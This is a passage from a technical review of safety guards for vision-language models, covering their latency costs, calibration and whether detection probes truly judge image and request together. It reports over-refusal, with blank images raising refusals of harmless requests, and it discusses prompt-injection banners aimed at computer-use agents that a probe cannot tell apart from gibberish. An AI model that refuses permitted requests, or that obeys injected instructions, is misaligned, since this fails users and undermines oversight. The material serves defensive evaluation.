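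Na suspects the image encoder, which stayed frozen while the rest of the guard was trained. Na did not test this guess by training the encoder, and adding a separate trainable path for images did not improve overall results. Assistants also seem to react less to harmful scenes than to harmful words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions about harmful images. Refusals were more common, at 10% to 60%, when the image contained harmful writing. Refusing is not always right in such cases, but the difference suggests that the models respond mainly to the words.

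ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and held back 87.7% of the harmful text in a test that fed it answers one sentence at a time. Half of the stops came within the first 7% of the answer. The harm in these answers appeared early, so the test shows less about how well the guard handles answers that become harmful late.

ResponseGuard also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, too many for a public assistant. Checking every sentence gives the guard many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, a harmless answer of ten sentences would have a 26% chance of being interrupted. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 barely reduced the share of harmful answers caught, to 94.3%, but Na gives no false-alarm rate for that setting. A builder could also send uncertain cases to a person or a slower model. When Na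 set aside the half of the test cases on which ResponseGuard was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

### The spoiled dish, word by word

Suppose a user gives a model protected by SafeRI a photo of a stew with a patch of mould and asks how to serve it. The scores here are invented. At the end of prefill, the recogniser gives a risk of 0.1, because nothing in the request resembles its training examples. The model begins: "There is a green patch on the surface. Scrape". When the model chooses the next word, "it", the risk rises to 0.85. That word is output unchanged, and the adapter becomes active from the following word. The answer continues with a warning that mould can spread below the surface and advice to throw the stew away.

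The gate may then close partway through the warning, and the original model writes the rest. If the model adds "However, if you boil it", the recogniser can react again.

The model might instead write, "Warm the stew gently, ladle it into bowls and add some parsley." Nothing in this sentence sounds dangerous, so the risk score may never rise, and the user would then get the serving advice. SafeRI scores 56.92 on MSSBench, not far above the 50 a model would get by ignoring the scene, which suggests that this could happen often. Immune's reward model would probably give the sentence a good score too, since its only input is text.

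ResponseGuard would at least receive both the picture and the advice, although pictures are its weak point. If it did detect a danger, it would only stop the answer, so the builder would have to add a message explaining that the food looked unsafe.

Better training examples might help SafeRI with such cases. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) pairs each harmful image once with an ordinary question that deserves an answer and once with a question that is harmful only in combination with the image. In one example, the image combines a meal with smoking, and the user asks how to enjoy "this meal" without guilt. The training answer declines and suggests having water or taking a walk instead of smoking.

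A builder who paired requests about the stew in this way would have to cut the training answer to the serving request before the advice begins. The sentence about parsley contains no risky word at which to cut, so the recogniser would have to learn the danger from the picture and the question.

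## What each method costs in delay, and how much it explains

A safeguard that spots mould in a photo of a stew also delays the answer for people whose stew is fresh. The delay depends on the method, the length of the answers and the share of requests that are harmful.

### Four measures of delay

The time to first word runs from the moment a user sends a request until the answer starts to appear. The time per word is the gap between each word and the next. Models write in tokens, so researchers usually measure both in tokens. For an answer of n tokens:

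total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per token

Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a system handles per second across all its users. Processing requests in batches usually raises throughput, but each request may have to wait for the rest of its batch.

A safeguard can add little to the total response time but greatly delay the first word. ECSO and ETA check a finished draft, so the user sees nothing until the model has written all of it. Suppose a model starts its answer after 0.1 seconds and finishes after 7.5, and the check takes another 0.1 seconds. The total time rises by about 1%, but the time to first word goes from 0.1 to 7.6 seconds.

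ETA could avoid most of this wait. The algorithm published by Ding and colleagues writes a full draft and computes both scores for every request. But ETA intervenes only if both scores are unsafe, so a safe CLIP image score already rules out an intervention. The system could then skip the reward model and show the answer as the model writes it, with the same results. On TextVQA, the image score raised a false alarm on 4.44% of questions, so the first word would appear almost immediately for more than 95% of them.

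GuardAlign changes the input and needs no draft, so its answers can also appear word by word. Zhu and colleagues write that its detection step adds no computation, but this can't be literally true, because the system has to encode every patch with CLIP and find a transport plan for each of eight categories. It can encode the 80 phrasings of harm in advance because they never change. The strengthened attention involves only the prompt, so it happens during prefill and doesn't slow each new word.

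### The average and the slowest cases

Many safeguards run a check on every request and do something slower when it raises a flag. Their average cost is:

expected added delay = cost of checking + share flagged × cost of acting

The share flagged depends on the traffic:

share flagged = (share harmful × share of those flagged) + (share harmless × share of those flagged)

Zhang and colleagues measured a system of this kind on Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe checks every request in 0.234 milliseconds, and those it flags go to a separate safety pass that takes 95.82 milliseconds. The delay averaged 22.6 milliseconds on VSCBench, a set of image-request pairs, half of them unsafe. On its own, the probe flagged 41.3% of the unsafe cases and 3.0% of the safe ones, or about 22% of the total, so the formula gives 0.234 + 0.22 × 95.82, or about 21 milliseconds.

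If only 1% of requests are unsafe, the share flagged falls to 3.4% and the average delay to about 3.5 milliseconds, which makes the same system look six times faster. The slowest cases don't improve, because every flagged request still takes 96 milliseconds. The 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of requests stay within, would be 0.2 milliseconds, while the 99th percentile would be 96. Nearly nine in ten flagged requests would be harmless.

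Another test reversed the order, so that the safety pass checked only the requests that the probe had not flagged. This sent 90% to 93% of test requests to the slow safety pass. With mostly harmless traffic, the share would be about 97%, so the probe would save almost no time.

The mix of harmful and harmless requests can even reverse which of two methods is faster on average. In an invented example, method A takes 0.1 seconds to check a draft and another 20 seconds to rewrite it if the check raises a flag. It flags 40% of harmful requests and 0.34% of harmless ones, which is ETA's false-alarm rate on TextVQA. Method B always takes 0.5 seconds because it cleans up every picture in advance.

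| | Average added delay, all requests harmful | Average added delay, 1% harmful | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check, then rewrite if flagged | 8.1 s | 0.25 s | 20.1 s |
| B: same work on every request | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |

A is 16 times slower than B on a harmful test set. In ordinary use it is twice as fast on average, but about one user in 136 waits an extra 20 seconds, and almost half of those users asked something harmless. Builders therefore need timings from ordinary questions to estimate the average delay in a public service, and timings from a safety benchmark to see how long users wait after a flag.

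### Why short refusals look fast

A safeguard can seem to speed a model up by shortening its answers. Ma and colleagues timed SafeRI on 20 harmful requests from SPA-VL, one at a time, on a single Nvidia H200 processor. They don't name the model next to these timings, but it is probably Qwen3.5-9B, their main one. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Setting | Time per answer (s) | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Time per token (ms) |
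|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7.525 | 32.692 | about 246 | 31 |
| Adapter always on | 5.023 | 13.627 | about 68 | 73 |
| SafeRI, adapter gated | 8.929 | 20.543 | about 183 | 49 |

Leaving the adapter on cut the time per answer by a third, even though each token took more than twice as long, because the model wrote short refusals where it had previously given detailed harmful help. On harmless questions, good answers should stay about as long as before, so the adapter would make them slower.

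Ma and colleagues point out that fixed delays, such as the time to encode the image, make up a larger share of the total time for short answers. That can't explain the whole difference. If the adapter added no time per token, the fixed delay would have to be about 4 seconds per request to match the first two rows, but prefill took only 0.068 seconds on the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B. The adapter, or the way the program applies it, must therefore slow down each token. A builder who wanted the adapter always on could add its weights to the model's own before serving, which would remove the extra multiplications.

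SafeRI took 19% longer than the unprotected model while writing about a quarter fewer tokens. Its recogniser has only 8,194 parameters, so running it should take almost no time. The delay more likely comes from reading the score and switching the adapter at every step, which better engineering might reduce. None of the 20 requests was harmless, so the timings don't measure how much SafeRI slows the model when the gate stays closed. If each token still took 49 milliseconds, a harmless answer of 246 tokens would take 12 seconds instead of 7.5.

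To compare methods fairly, a builder can have the model generate the same number of tokens with each method and report the time per token. The builder can then separately report how each method changes the length of answers when the token count isn't fixed.

### A probe compared with a second look

The 95.82-millisecond safety pass sends the picture and the request through the model again with a safety question. A second version needs less computation because it reuses the key-value cache, the intermediate results a model stores so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. It then processes only the added question. Zhang and colleagues timed both on an Nvidia H20, in milliseconds per request.

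| Check | Qwen3-VL-8B, one at a time | Qwen3-VL-8B, batches of 16 | SmolVLM2-2.2B, one at a time | SmolVLM2-2.2B, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on states already computed | 0.234 | 0.113 | 0.226 | 0.112 |
| Second look, reusing the cache | 45.271 | 10.716 | 31.839 | 5.573 |
| Second look from scratch | 95.817 | 59.681 | 223.407 | 156.154 |

In a separate run of the whole system, the probe lengthened Qwen3-VL-8B's prefill by 0.36% and SmolVLM2's by 0.16%. This probe averages the visual tokens. A probe on the last token of the prompt should add about the same delay or slightly less, because it skips the averaging.

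A second look from scratch takes more than twice as long on the smaller model as on the larger one, so a builder can't estimate this delay from parameter count. The speed ratio between methods also changes with batch size. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe is 193 times faster than the cached second look for single requests and 95 times faster in batches of 16. Zhang and colleagues compare methods only within one batch size, because dividing one method's single-request time by another's batched time would give a meaningless ratio.

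They also tested whether their timings were consistent. A version that reuses the encoded image but repeats everything else should save exactly the time the image encoder takes. The measured saving was within 1.87% of that time for both models at all batch sizes.

These results come from one program on one machine. They leave out the waiting and interference that occur when many users share a server, and the checks weren't matched for accuracy. The probe also didn't save memory, with peak use of 16.57 GiB compared with 16.53 GiB for the second look.

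### Steering, captions and word-by-word correction

Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state takes a few thousand additions per layer, which is tiny compared with the rest of the model's work. Steering adds more delay when the vector has to be computed for each request. CMRM's per-request version adds two passes, one without the image and one with a meaningless image. At 68 milliseconds per prefill, running them one after the other would take up to 136 milliseconds, though the text-only pass should be quicker. CMRM's shared vector needs neither pass.

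ShiftDC needs a written caption and another pass for every request, harmless or not. In SafeRI's timings, the unprotected model takes 31 milliseconds per token. At that speed, a 60-token caption would delay the first word by about 1.8 seconds. ECSO also writes a caption, but only after it flags a problem.

Correction during decoding can slow every word. Immune's 8-billion-parameter reward model runs at every step and may need at least as much computation as the assistant. The decoding method called SafeSteer runs each candidate through the assistant, but only needs to do so for the first few steps.

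Model size affects how large a delay looks as a percentage. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a defence that scores each request's risk and adds harmless examples to the prompt in uncertain cases.

| Model | Without defence (s) | With defence (s) | Added (s) | Added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 17.6 |
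| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.18 | 13.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.11 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 | 3.13 | 0.27 | 9.4 |

The paper attributes the falling percentages to the detector, which takes nearly the same time for every model. That explains only part of the pattern, because the total added time doubles from the smallest model to the largest. The larger models probably take longer to process the added examples. Users notice the added seconds, which increase even as the percentage falls.

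### Ten seconds of reasoning

Na timed the reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, on an Nvidia RTX A6000. It wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took a median of 10.12 seconds. ResponseGuard, which writes nothing, was about 150 times faster, at 67.6 milliseconds. A version of the reasoning guard tuned to write less would be only about 1.1 times as fast as the original, according to an estimate based on the tokens it saves.

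The ratio of 150 seems to apply to text. Na reports that an image adds a fixed 88 milliseconds, which would bring ResponseGuard to about 156 milliseconds and reduce the ratio to about 65. The gap is still large, but 65 is the better figure for a safeguard that reads images.

The difference grows when a guard has to check every sentence. An answer of 246 tokens contains about 12 sentences of 20 tokens each. At 10.12 seconds per check, the reasoning guard would need about two minutes to check an answer that takes the model 7.5 seconds to write. ResponseGuard could check one sentence while the model writes the next. If the system held back each sentence until it passed, the user would see the first one after about 0.8 seconds, roughly 0.6 to write it and 0.16 to check it. These figures are rough because they combine timings from different machines.

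The reasoning guard scored higher than ResponseGuard on requests with images, and the extra time might be worthwhile if the reasoning made it better at judging pictures. But only about 6% of its attention went to image tokens when it gave its verdict, compared with the 47% they would have received if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. A one-dimensional classifier on its hidden states at that point also separated harmful from harmless cases less well on images (AUROC 0.750) than on text (0.909).

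A guard that pays little attention to the image at the verdict could still have used it, by describing it earlier in its reasoning and basing the verdict on that description. Na acknowledges that attention alone can't show whether a model used an image. It would help to measure attention to the image while the guard writes its reasoning, and to swap the image and check whether the reasoning and verdict change.

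Na also had the guard write its reasoning five times for the same case. Two versions led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, and longer reasoning was no more likely to be correct. Na suggests that the guard's verdict may be fixed before it writes any reasoning. The stable verdicts fit that explanation, but they also fit reasoning that works, since sound reasoning about the same case should reach the same verdict each time. A stronger test would delete the reasoning, or replace it with reasoning for the opposite verdict, and check whether the guard's verdict changes.

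### What a person can read from each signal

The table compares what different safeguards could show an operator. The caption's cost uses the rate of 31 milliseconds per token from above.

| Signal | What a person can read | When it is available | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption (ECSO, ShiftDC) | A description of the picture, which may leave out the hazard | Before the final answer; in ECSO, only after a flagged draft | About 1.8 s for 60 tokens |
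| Written reasoning (GuardReasoner-VL-3B) | An argument and a verdict | After about 238 tokens | 10.12 s |
| Named score with a location (GuardAlign, COMIC) | The suspicious part of the picture and a kind of harm or action | Before prefill | CLIP on every patch, or text recognition and object detection |
| Named concept (DACO) | Which concepts the method removed and how much of each | During the first 50 tokens of the answer | About 4% more arithmetic for each of those tokens |
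| Unnamed direction (CMRM's shared vector, VLM-Guard, MARS) | How far a hidden state lies along the direction | During prefill | A few sums over the hidden state |
| Probe score | One number | At the end of prefill | 0.234 ms |

DACO's 4% is an estimate based on the number of multiplications. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary of 14,336 entries, its encoder needs about 59 million multiplications per layer, or 290 million over five layers. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion per token. The added time could be more or less than 4%, depending on the implementation.

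GuardAlign adds up each patch's scores across all eight categories, so an operator can see which patches it masked but not why. To learn why, a builder has to log the eight scores separately.

A score can be informative if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of cases scored at 0.7 are harmful. ResponseGuard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and a simple rescaling reduced the gap to 1.5. The reasoning guard writes a long argument, but 99.8% of its verdict scores were 0 or 1, so they were almost useless for telling close calls from obvious ones. When Na set a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

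Harmful requests are rarer in most services than in test sets, so a builder should repeat the calibration on a sample of real requests.

### Does more explanation cost more delay?

Writing more text before the verdict usually increases the delay, because the model produces tokens one at a time. Reasoning of 238 tokens takes longer to write than a 60-token caption, and both take far longer than computing a probe score.

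The rule doesn't hold for other signals. An operator can learn more from DACO's list of named concepts than from an unnamed direction, and most of the extra work DACO requires happens before deployment, when developers collect examples and train the dictionary. ShiftDC is slow because it writes a caption for every request, yet the direction it changes has no name that a person could check. An operator could read the caption but couldn't tell from it which part altered the answer.

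A longer explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. The reasoning guard's argument is easy to follow, but it may not describe what led to the verdict. The names of DACO's entries have a similar weakness. A probe score explains very little, but it is the exact number the safeguard acted on.

Explanations can also come after the answer, because the person who wants to know why the system blocked something will usually look later. Na suggests writing the reasoning only for an audit and using the fast guard's scores to choose which cases to examine. If the system flags 3.4% of requests and a slower model explains each one afterwards, the explanations take 0.34 seconds of processor time per request, averaged over all requests, and no user waits for them.

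The drawback is that a second model gives its own account of the case, which may not match the reason for the first model's decision. It might write that the food looks mouldy when the probe reacted to the style of the photograph. An audit log should therefore label the explanation as a separate assessment and keep the original score next to it. If the explanation and the score often disagree, those cases are worth investigating.

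### A design for 50 milliseconds

A voice assistant might have 50 milliseconds to spare before it starts to speak. This rules out captions, written reasoning and any check on a finished draft. A last-token probe fits easily within that limit and can use both the picture and the request.

A cached second look, which takes 45 milliseconds on Qwen3-VL-8B and 32 on SmolVLM2-2.2B, would also fall just within the limit, but a busy server could push it over. It also uses much more processor time on every request. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, second looks caught more hazards than the probe on Qwen3-VL-8B but fewer on SmolVLM2-2.2B, so the extra time is worth considering only after a test on the builder's own model.

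The second look shouldn't overrule the probe. On SmolVLM2-2.2B, the probe alone caught 34.9% of the VSCBench hazards, but the system caught 4.2% when it acted only if both raised a flag.

When a probe flags an input, the assistant could add a fixed steering vector or open with a caution, neither of which needs another full pass. A mild response suits a probe better than an outright refusal, because most flags in ordinary traffic will be false. If the probe wrongly flagged a question about serving fresh stew, the user would still get the advice, along with an unnecessary caution. The system would save the probe's score and leave any written explanation for later.

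### A design for 20 seconds

A service that answers emailed photographs can take 20 seconds and send the reply in one piece, so the time to first word doesn't matter. The model can write a full draft and then check the picture, the request and the draft together. This gives it the best chance of catching serving advice that is usually fine but dangerous for the stew in the picture.

At the speeds above, the draft takes 7.5 seconds and the check takes about 0.1 seconds, or slightly more because it also reads the draft. If the check finds a problem, the model writes a new answer with an instruction to name the hazard, which takes another 7.5 seconds and brings the total to about 15. If the service flags 5% of requests, the average is about 8 seconds.

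The second attempt should keep both the picture and any caption, because a caption could leave out the mould. Pictures of harmful text are an exception, because ECSO did better on them when it removed the image. The service could use text recognition to detect these pictures and handle them separately.

Writing out the reasoning for ten seconds would bring the total time for a flagged reply to about 25 seconds, which is over the budget. The service can send the reply first and write the reasoning for the reviewer afterwards.

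Both designs also need a rule for checks that don't finish in time. The email service can hold the reply and run the check again. The voice assistant has to start speaking, so it should use the cautious opening whenever the probe's score is missing. The builder should count those cases separately from cases the probe flagged.

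## Testing whether the safeguard understands the situation

A probe that runs in a fraction of a millisecond is no use if it reacts to the style of a photograph instead of the danger in it. The study by Zhang and colleagues that supplied the spoiled dish is mainly about how to tell the difference. Reports of a working safeguard often run together three claims that the study tests separately:

- The labels in the test set depend on both the picture and the request.
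- The model's hidden states hold the information needed to judge the two together.
- A probe on those states catches danger in new inputs without too many false alarms.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. A probe can score well on a test set whose labels depend only on the picture. A model can also contain the right information in a form that a probe trained on one collection of photographs can't detect in another.

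### Labels that the picture gives away

Zhang and colleagues first examined the test sets. They trained a simple classifier on a coarse grid of each picture's colours, without using a vision-language model, and checked how well it separated safe cases from unsafe ones. They also counted how many images appear with more than one request.

| Test set | Records | Images | Images with several requests | AUROC from colours alone |
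|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 29 | 0.593 |
| MSSBench (chat) | 1,200 | 578 | 578 | 0.586 |
| MOSSBench (one part) | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 557 | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 236 | 1.000 |

Colours alone almost determine the answer on the last three sets. But the VLGuard figure of 0.989 can't apply to all 1,558 records, because many VLGuard images appear once with a safe request and once with an unsafe one, and any rule that uses only the picture must give both the same score. By the study's calculation, even a rule that scored each image by how often it was labelled unsafe would reach only 0.721. The 0.989 probably comes from comparing harmful pictures with harmless ones, and a probe trained on those pictures could still learn to rely on colour.

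On VSCBench and MSSBench, an image's colours are a poor predictor of its label, but the image as a whole is a good one. Probes that averaged the visual tokens, and so had no access to the request, reached AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.899 on images held out from training. In MSSBench, each image has the same label for all its requests, so a probe can ignore the request without losing accuracy.

Such a probe may have learned to recognise hazards, or only to recognise where the pictures came from. Barrios and Barrios found that the safe chat photographs in MSSBench come from COCO and the unsafe ones from web searches, which explains why 82.3% of them can be labelled correctly from image size alone. The colour test missed this cue, so a builder needs to check file properties as well as pixels.

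A model may not use a shortcut that exists in the data. When Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench picture to the same size, the AUROC of the two best small models fell by only 0.013 and 0.006. But those models gave their own verdicts and had not trained on the labels. A probe does train on the labels, so it will pick up anything that predicts them.

A model can also predict the label from the request alone. HoliSafe, which Xiao and colleagues used to compare harmful text with harmful images, includes pairs of cases that share a picture. Molmo2-O-7B still distinguished the labels with an AUROC of 0.914 when the picture was removed.

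### Why visual tokens can't reflect a later request

When the image comes before the request, visual tokens don't attend to the request at any layer, so the average of their hidden states contains no information about it. Changing the request made no difference to the visual states in this order, but when Zhang and colleagues put the request first, changing it altered those states by as much as 155.7 in the deeper layers.

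Their first attempt at this check had a flaw that a builder could easily repeat. The visual states in Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to change with the request, even though the image came first. This happened because requests of different lengths changed the order in which the processor added up rounded numbers. Meaningless filler moved the states more than removing the request did. The difference disappeared once the researchers padded all the requests to the same length.

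A probe on the last token of the prompt can use both the image and the request, but a change in its score when the request changes doesn't show that the request makes the score more accurate. Zhang and colleagues replaced or swapped requests on VSCBench and MSSBench, which flipped between 10% and 33% of the probe's decisions on unseen images. They then trained new probes on states computed without the real request. These did at least as well as the originals in 12 of 16 combinations of model, layer and test set, and in the other four the request added less than 0.02 to the AUROC. The request therefore flipped decisions by shifting the hidden state, without improving the probe's judgement.

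### One photograph, two requests

When each photograph is paired with both a harmless request and a harmful one, a probe cannot tell which request is harmful from the image alone. Zhang and colleagues built 198 such pairs from MOSSBench. An image-only probe scored exactly 0.5, as the design guarantees, while a last-token probe given both the image and the request scored 0.939 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.907 on SmolVLM2-2.2B.

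Probes can score this well from the wording of the request alone, so a high score does not show understanding of the situation. When a plain grey picture of the same size replaced the photograph, new probes reached 0.9645 and 0.936, slightly better than the probes given the real photograph.

The probes without photographs still reached 0.976 and 0.973 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 listed hazard words, so obvious danger words don't explain their scores. Harmless and harmful requests also differed in phrasing and in what they referred to.

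### The four-way test

To remove both shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues combined two scenes with two kinds of request. One scene is safe and the other hazardous. One request asks the model to describe the picture, and the other asks for help with an action that is dangerous only in the hazardous scene. For the dish, the four cases are:

| | "What is in this picture?" | "How do I serve this dish?" |
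|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

A probe passes if it gives the unsafe case the highest score of the four. A rule that uses only the picture gives both cases with spoiled food the same score. At best those two tie for first place, and breaking the tie at random picks the unsafe case half the time. A rule that uses only the request has the same problem with the two cases about serving, so no rule of either kind can pass more than 50% of the time.

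An ordinary AUROC over all the cases is less strict. With either rule, the unsafe case can score higher than two of the three safe ones and tie with the third, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.833. A builder might therefore be impressed by the score of a probe that ignores half its input.

The full test has 600 groups of four, built from 300 MSSBench chat cases. The share of groups in which each probe ranked the unsafe case first was:

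| What the probe receives | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| Image and request, encoded separately and joined | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and request, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

These probes read layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 7 of SmolVLM2-2.2B. The results in the last row are good evidence that the hidden states hold information about both the scene and the request. The results also depend on the layer. Near the end of the network, the probes passed only 83.1% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B (layer 35) and 55.6% for SmolVLM2-2.2B (layer 23), worse than joining separate encodings at the same depth.

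### Adding up is not the same as combining

The third row of the table limits what we can conclude from the fourth. For the third row, the model processed the image and the request separately, and the probe received the two hidden states side by side. The model could not relate the image to the request, yet the probe passed nearly as often as in the fourth row. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference is 2.8 points, or three to four groups if a fifth of the 600 were kept for testing.

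This can work through simple addition. A rule that gives one point for spoiled food and one point for a request to act scores the four cases 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the unsafe case scores highest. The rule checks only whether the scene looks bad and whether the user wants to do something, and includes nothing about spoiled food making people ill.

For many safeguards that would be good enough, but it fails when different scenes make different actions dangerous. Take a dry wood beside a calm stream and a wet wood beside a flooded one. Lighting a campfire is dangerous only in the dry wood, and wading across is dangerous only in the flood. Suppose a rule adds a score for the scene to a score for the request. The two dangerous cases then add up to:

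dry + campfire + flood + wading

The two safe cases, wading in the calm stream and lighting a campfire in the wet wood, add up to exactly the same total as the two dangerous ones, so the rule can't rank both dangerous cases above both safe ones. A builder who wants evidence that the safeguard relates the action to the scene should test it on groups like this, which the published test does not include.

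Another weakness of the published test is that all its requests for a description come from a list of eight, so a probe could learn to recognise those phrasings. Zhang and colleagues did not test the probe on new phrasings.

### Unseen images

MSSBench uses each photograph with several requests. Splitting the data by request can put the same photograph in both the training and test sets, which lets a probe succeed by memorizing it. This happened to 58.5% of the MSSBench records. With that overlap, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B caught 88.0% of unsafe cases, but it caught 29.9% when the researchers kept every test image out of training.

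The next table gives all the results on unseen images. Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of a separate group of safe cases. The "second look" columns show results for a probe on the hidden states from the slower safety pass.

| Model and test set | Probe: caught | Probe: false alarms | Second look: caught | Second look: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41.3% | 3.0% | 52.9% | 2.4% |
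| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 29.9% | 2.2% | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.9% | 2.4% | 10.1% | 5.4% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40.3% | 6.7% | 26.0% | 3.3% |

The fast probe had an AUROC of 0.899 on MSSBench with Qwen3-VL-8B, but it still missed seven hazards in ten. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no public service could use. A report on a safeguard should therefore give the share of hazards caught at a stated rate of false alarms.

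These probes also differ from the ones in the four-way test. They average the visual tokens and can't use the request, which doesn't hurt their performance here because the labels depend on the picture. The results therefore measure how well the probes screen images and don't show whether they understand a situation.

### Another test set

Probes trained on VSCBench did little better than guessing on MSSBench, and so did probes trained on MSSBench and tested on VSCBench. Across two models and four layers, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67.

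A probe can fail on new data because its scores shift or because it no longer ranks hazardous cases above safe ones. If every score rises by 0.3, raising the threshold by 0.3 fixes the problem, but no threshold can fix a faulty ranking. Zhang and colleagues found both problems when they tested probes trained on MSSBench on VSCBench. With their old thresholds, the probes raised false alarms on 55% to 80% of safe cases. New thresholds reduced false alarms to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of the hazards.

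The paper compares that with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the target set, but those figures come from the splits that let photographs overlap. The 30% to 41% caught on unseen images is a fairer comparison, and transferred probes still do much worse. The study reports no transfer results for the four-way probe, so how well the combined signal transfers is unknown.

### What this means for published probes

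Most published probes have not been tested this way. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, trains a linear probe on the output of each attention head as the model produces its first token, and finds many heads that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones on MM-SafetyBench. Zhang and colleagues list this method and HiddenDetect among the methods whose papers report neither same-image pairs nor a four-way test. They did not run their own tests on either method, so the published accuracy does not establish whether either one understands the situation.

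The same doubt applies to SASA, which detects danger after carrying a later layer's states back to an earlier one. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections. If colours can separate harmful VLGuard pictures from harmless ones in the same collection, they should separate the harmful pictures at least as easily from another collection's photographs. SASA's 94% on harmful VLGuard requests could therefore come partly from how the pictures look.

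In Wang and colleagues' matched test, where the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones, SASA still classified at least 96% of requests correctly. This makes it much less likely that the probe only tells collections apart, although flagging every request would have scored about 90% on the VLGuard part. Using similar-looking examples also doesn't ensure that a probe uses both inputs, as the grey pictures showed.

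Such a probe could still be used to detect pictures that are dangerous whatever the user types. The objection is to presenting it as able to judge everyday situations.

### A banner of nonsense

Computer-use agents, which are models that operate websites from screenshots, face a related problem. An attacker can put instructions for the agent in a banner on a page. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to detect such banners. The probe separated attacked screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

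They then kept the banner's position, font and colour and changed only what it contained. The probe stayed the same.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not tell a malicious instruction from gibberish. It mostly detected a banner with text on it. The 0.718 is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, since the malicious banner scored above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. But the test used only five different harmless instructions, and with 20 test cases the 0.489 could plausibly be anything from 0.33 to 0.65.

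Li and colleagues also hid instructions in a page's underlying text and in the output of the agent's tools. On these attacks the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771, while four simple numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. This shows that the test could be passed without reading any of the text. The four numbers would not work as a detector in practice, because no real service has a clean copy of each attacked page to compare.

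They advise limiting the claim to what the comparison supports. A builder with these results could say that the probe distinguishes clean screenshots from ones with this kind of banner, but not that it detects malicious instructions.

### Refusals caused by a blank picture

A model's refusals can also depend on something irrelevant in the image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this without an added safeguard, by attaching the same blank white picture to 100 ordinary requests and 100 that sound sensitive but are harmless. The table shows the percentage refused without and with the picture.

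| Model | Ordinary requests | Sensitive but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

The color and size of a blank picture can change how often a model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black picture than with a white one. Qwen3-VL-8B, run without any outside filter, had a refusal rate 16 points higher when a blank square was 1,536 pixels a side than when it was 256. Adding a similar number of text tokens did not raise refusals above the level without a picture, so longer input was not the reason. A developer could defend some extra caution if people tend to attach pictures to riskier requests, but that would not explain the differences between blank pictures.

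A blank picture can also make a model less careful. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 48% of harmful requests without a picture and 81% with a blank one attached. This is closer to the weakening of safety that CMRM and ShiftDC try to undo.

A test of over-refusal that uses only everyday questions about pleasant subjects would have missed most of this. The test also needs harmless questions about sensitive subjects, with and without an image. If the safeguard reads pictures, the test needs harmless requests about alarming scenes too, such as asking for a description of the spoiled dish.

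Zhang, Feng and colleagues give a formula for weighing the extra refusals against the harm prevented:

break-even factor = (share harmless / share harmful) × (rise in refusals of harmless requests / fall in harmful answers)

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a safeguard raises refusals of harmless requests by 3 percentage points and cuts harmful answers by 30 points. It then adds (99/1) × (3/30), or 9.9, needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, so it is worth having only if a harmful answer is at least about ten times as bad as a needless refusal. The builder has to make that judgement, and it will differ between a recipe assistant and a service for chemists.

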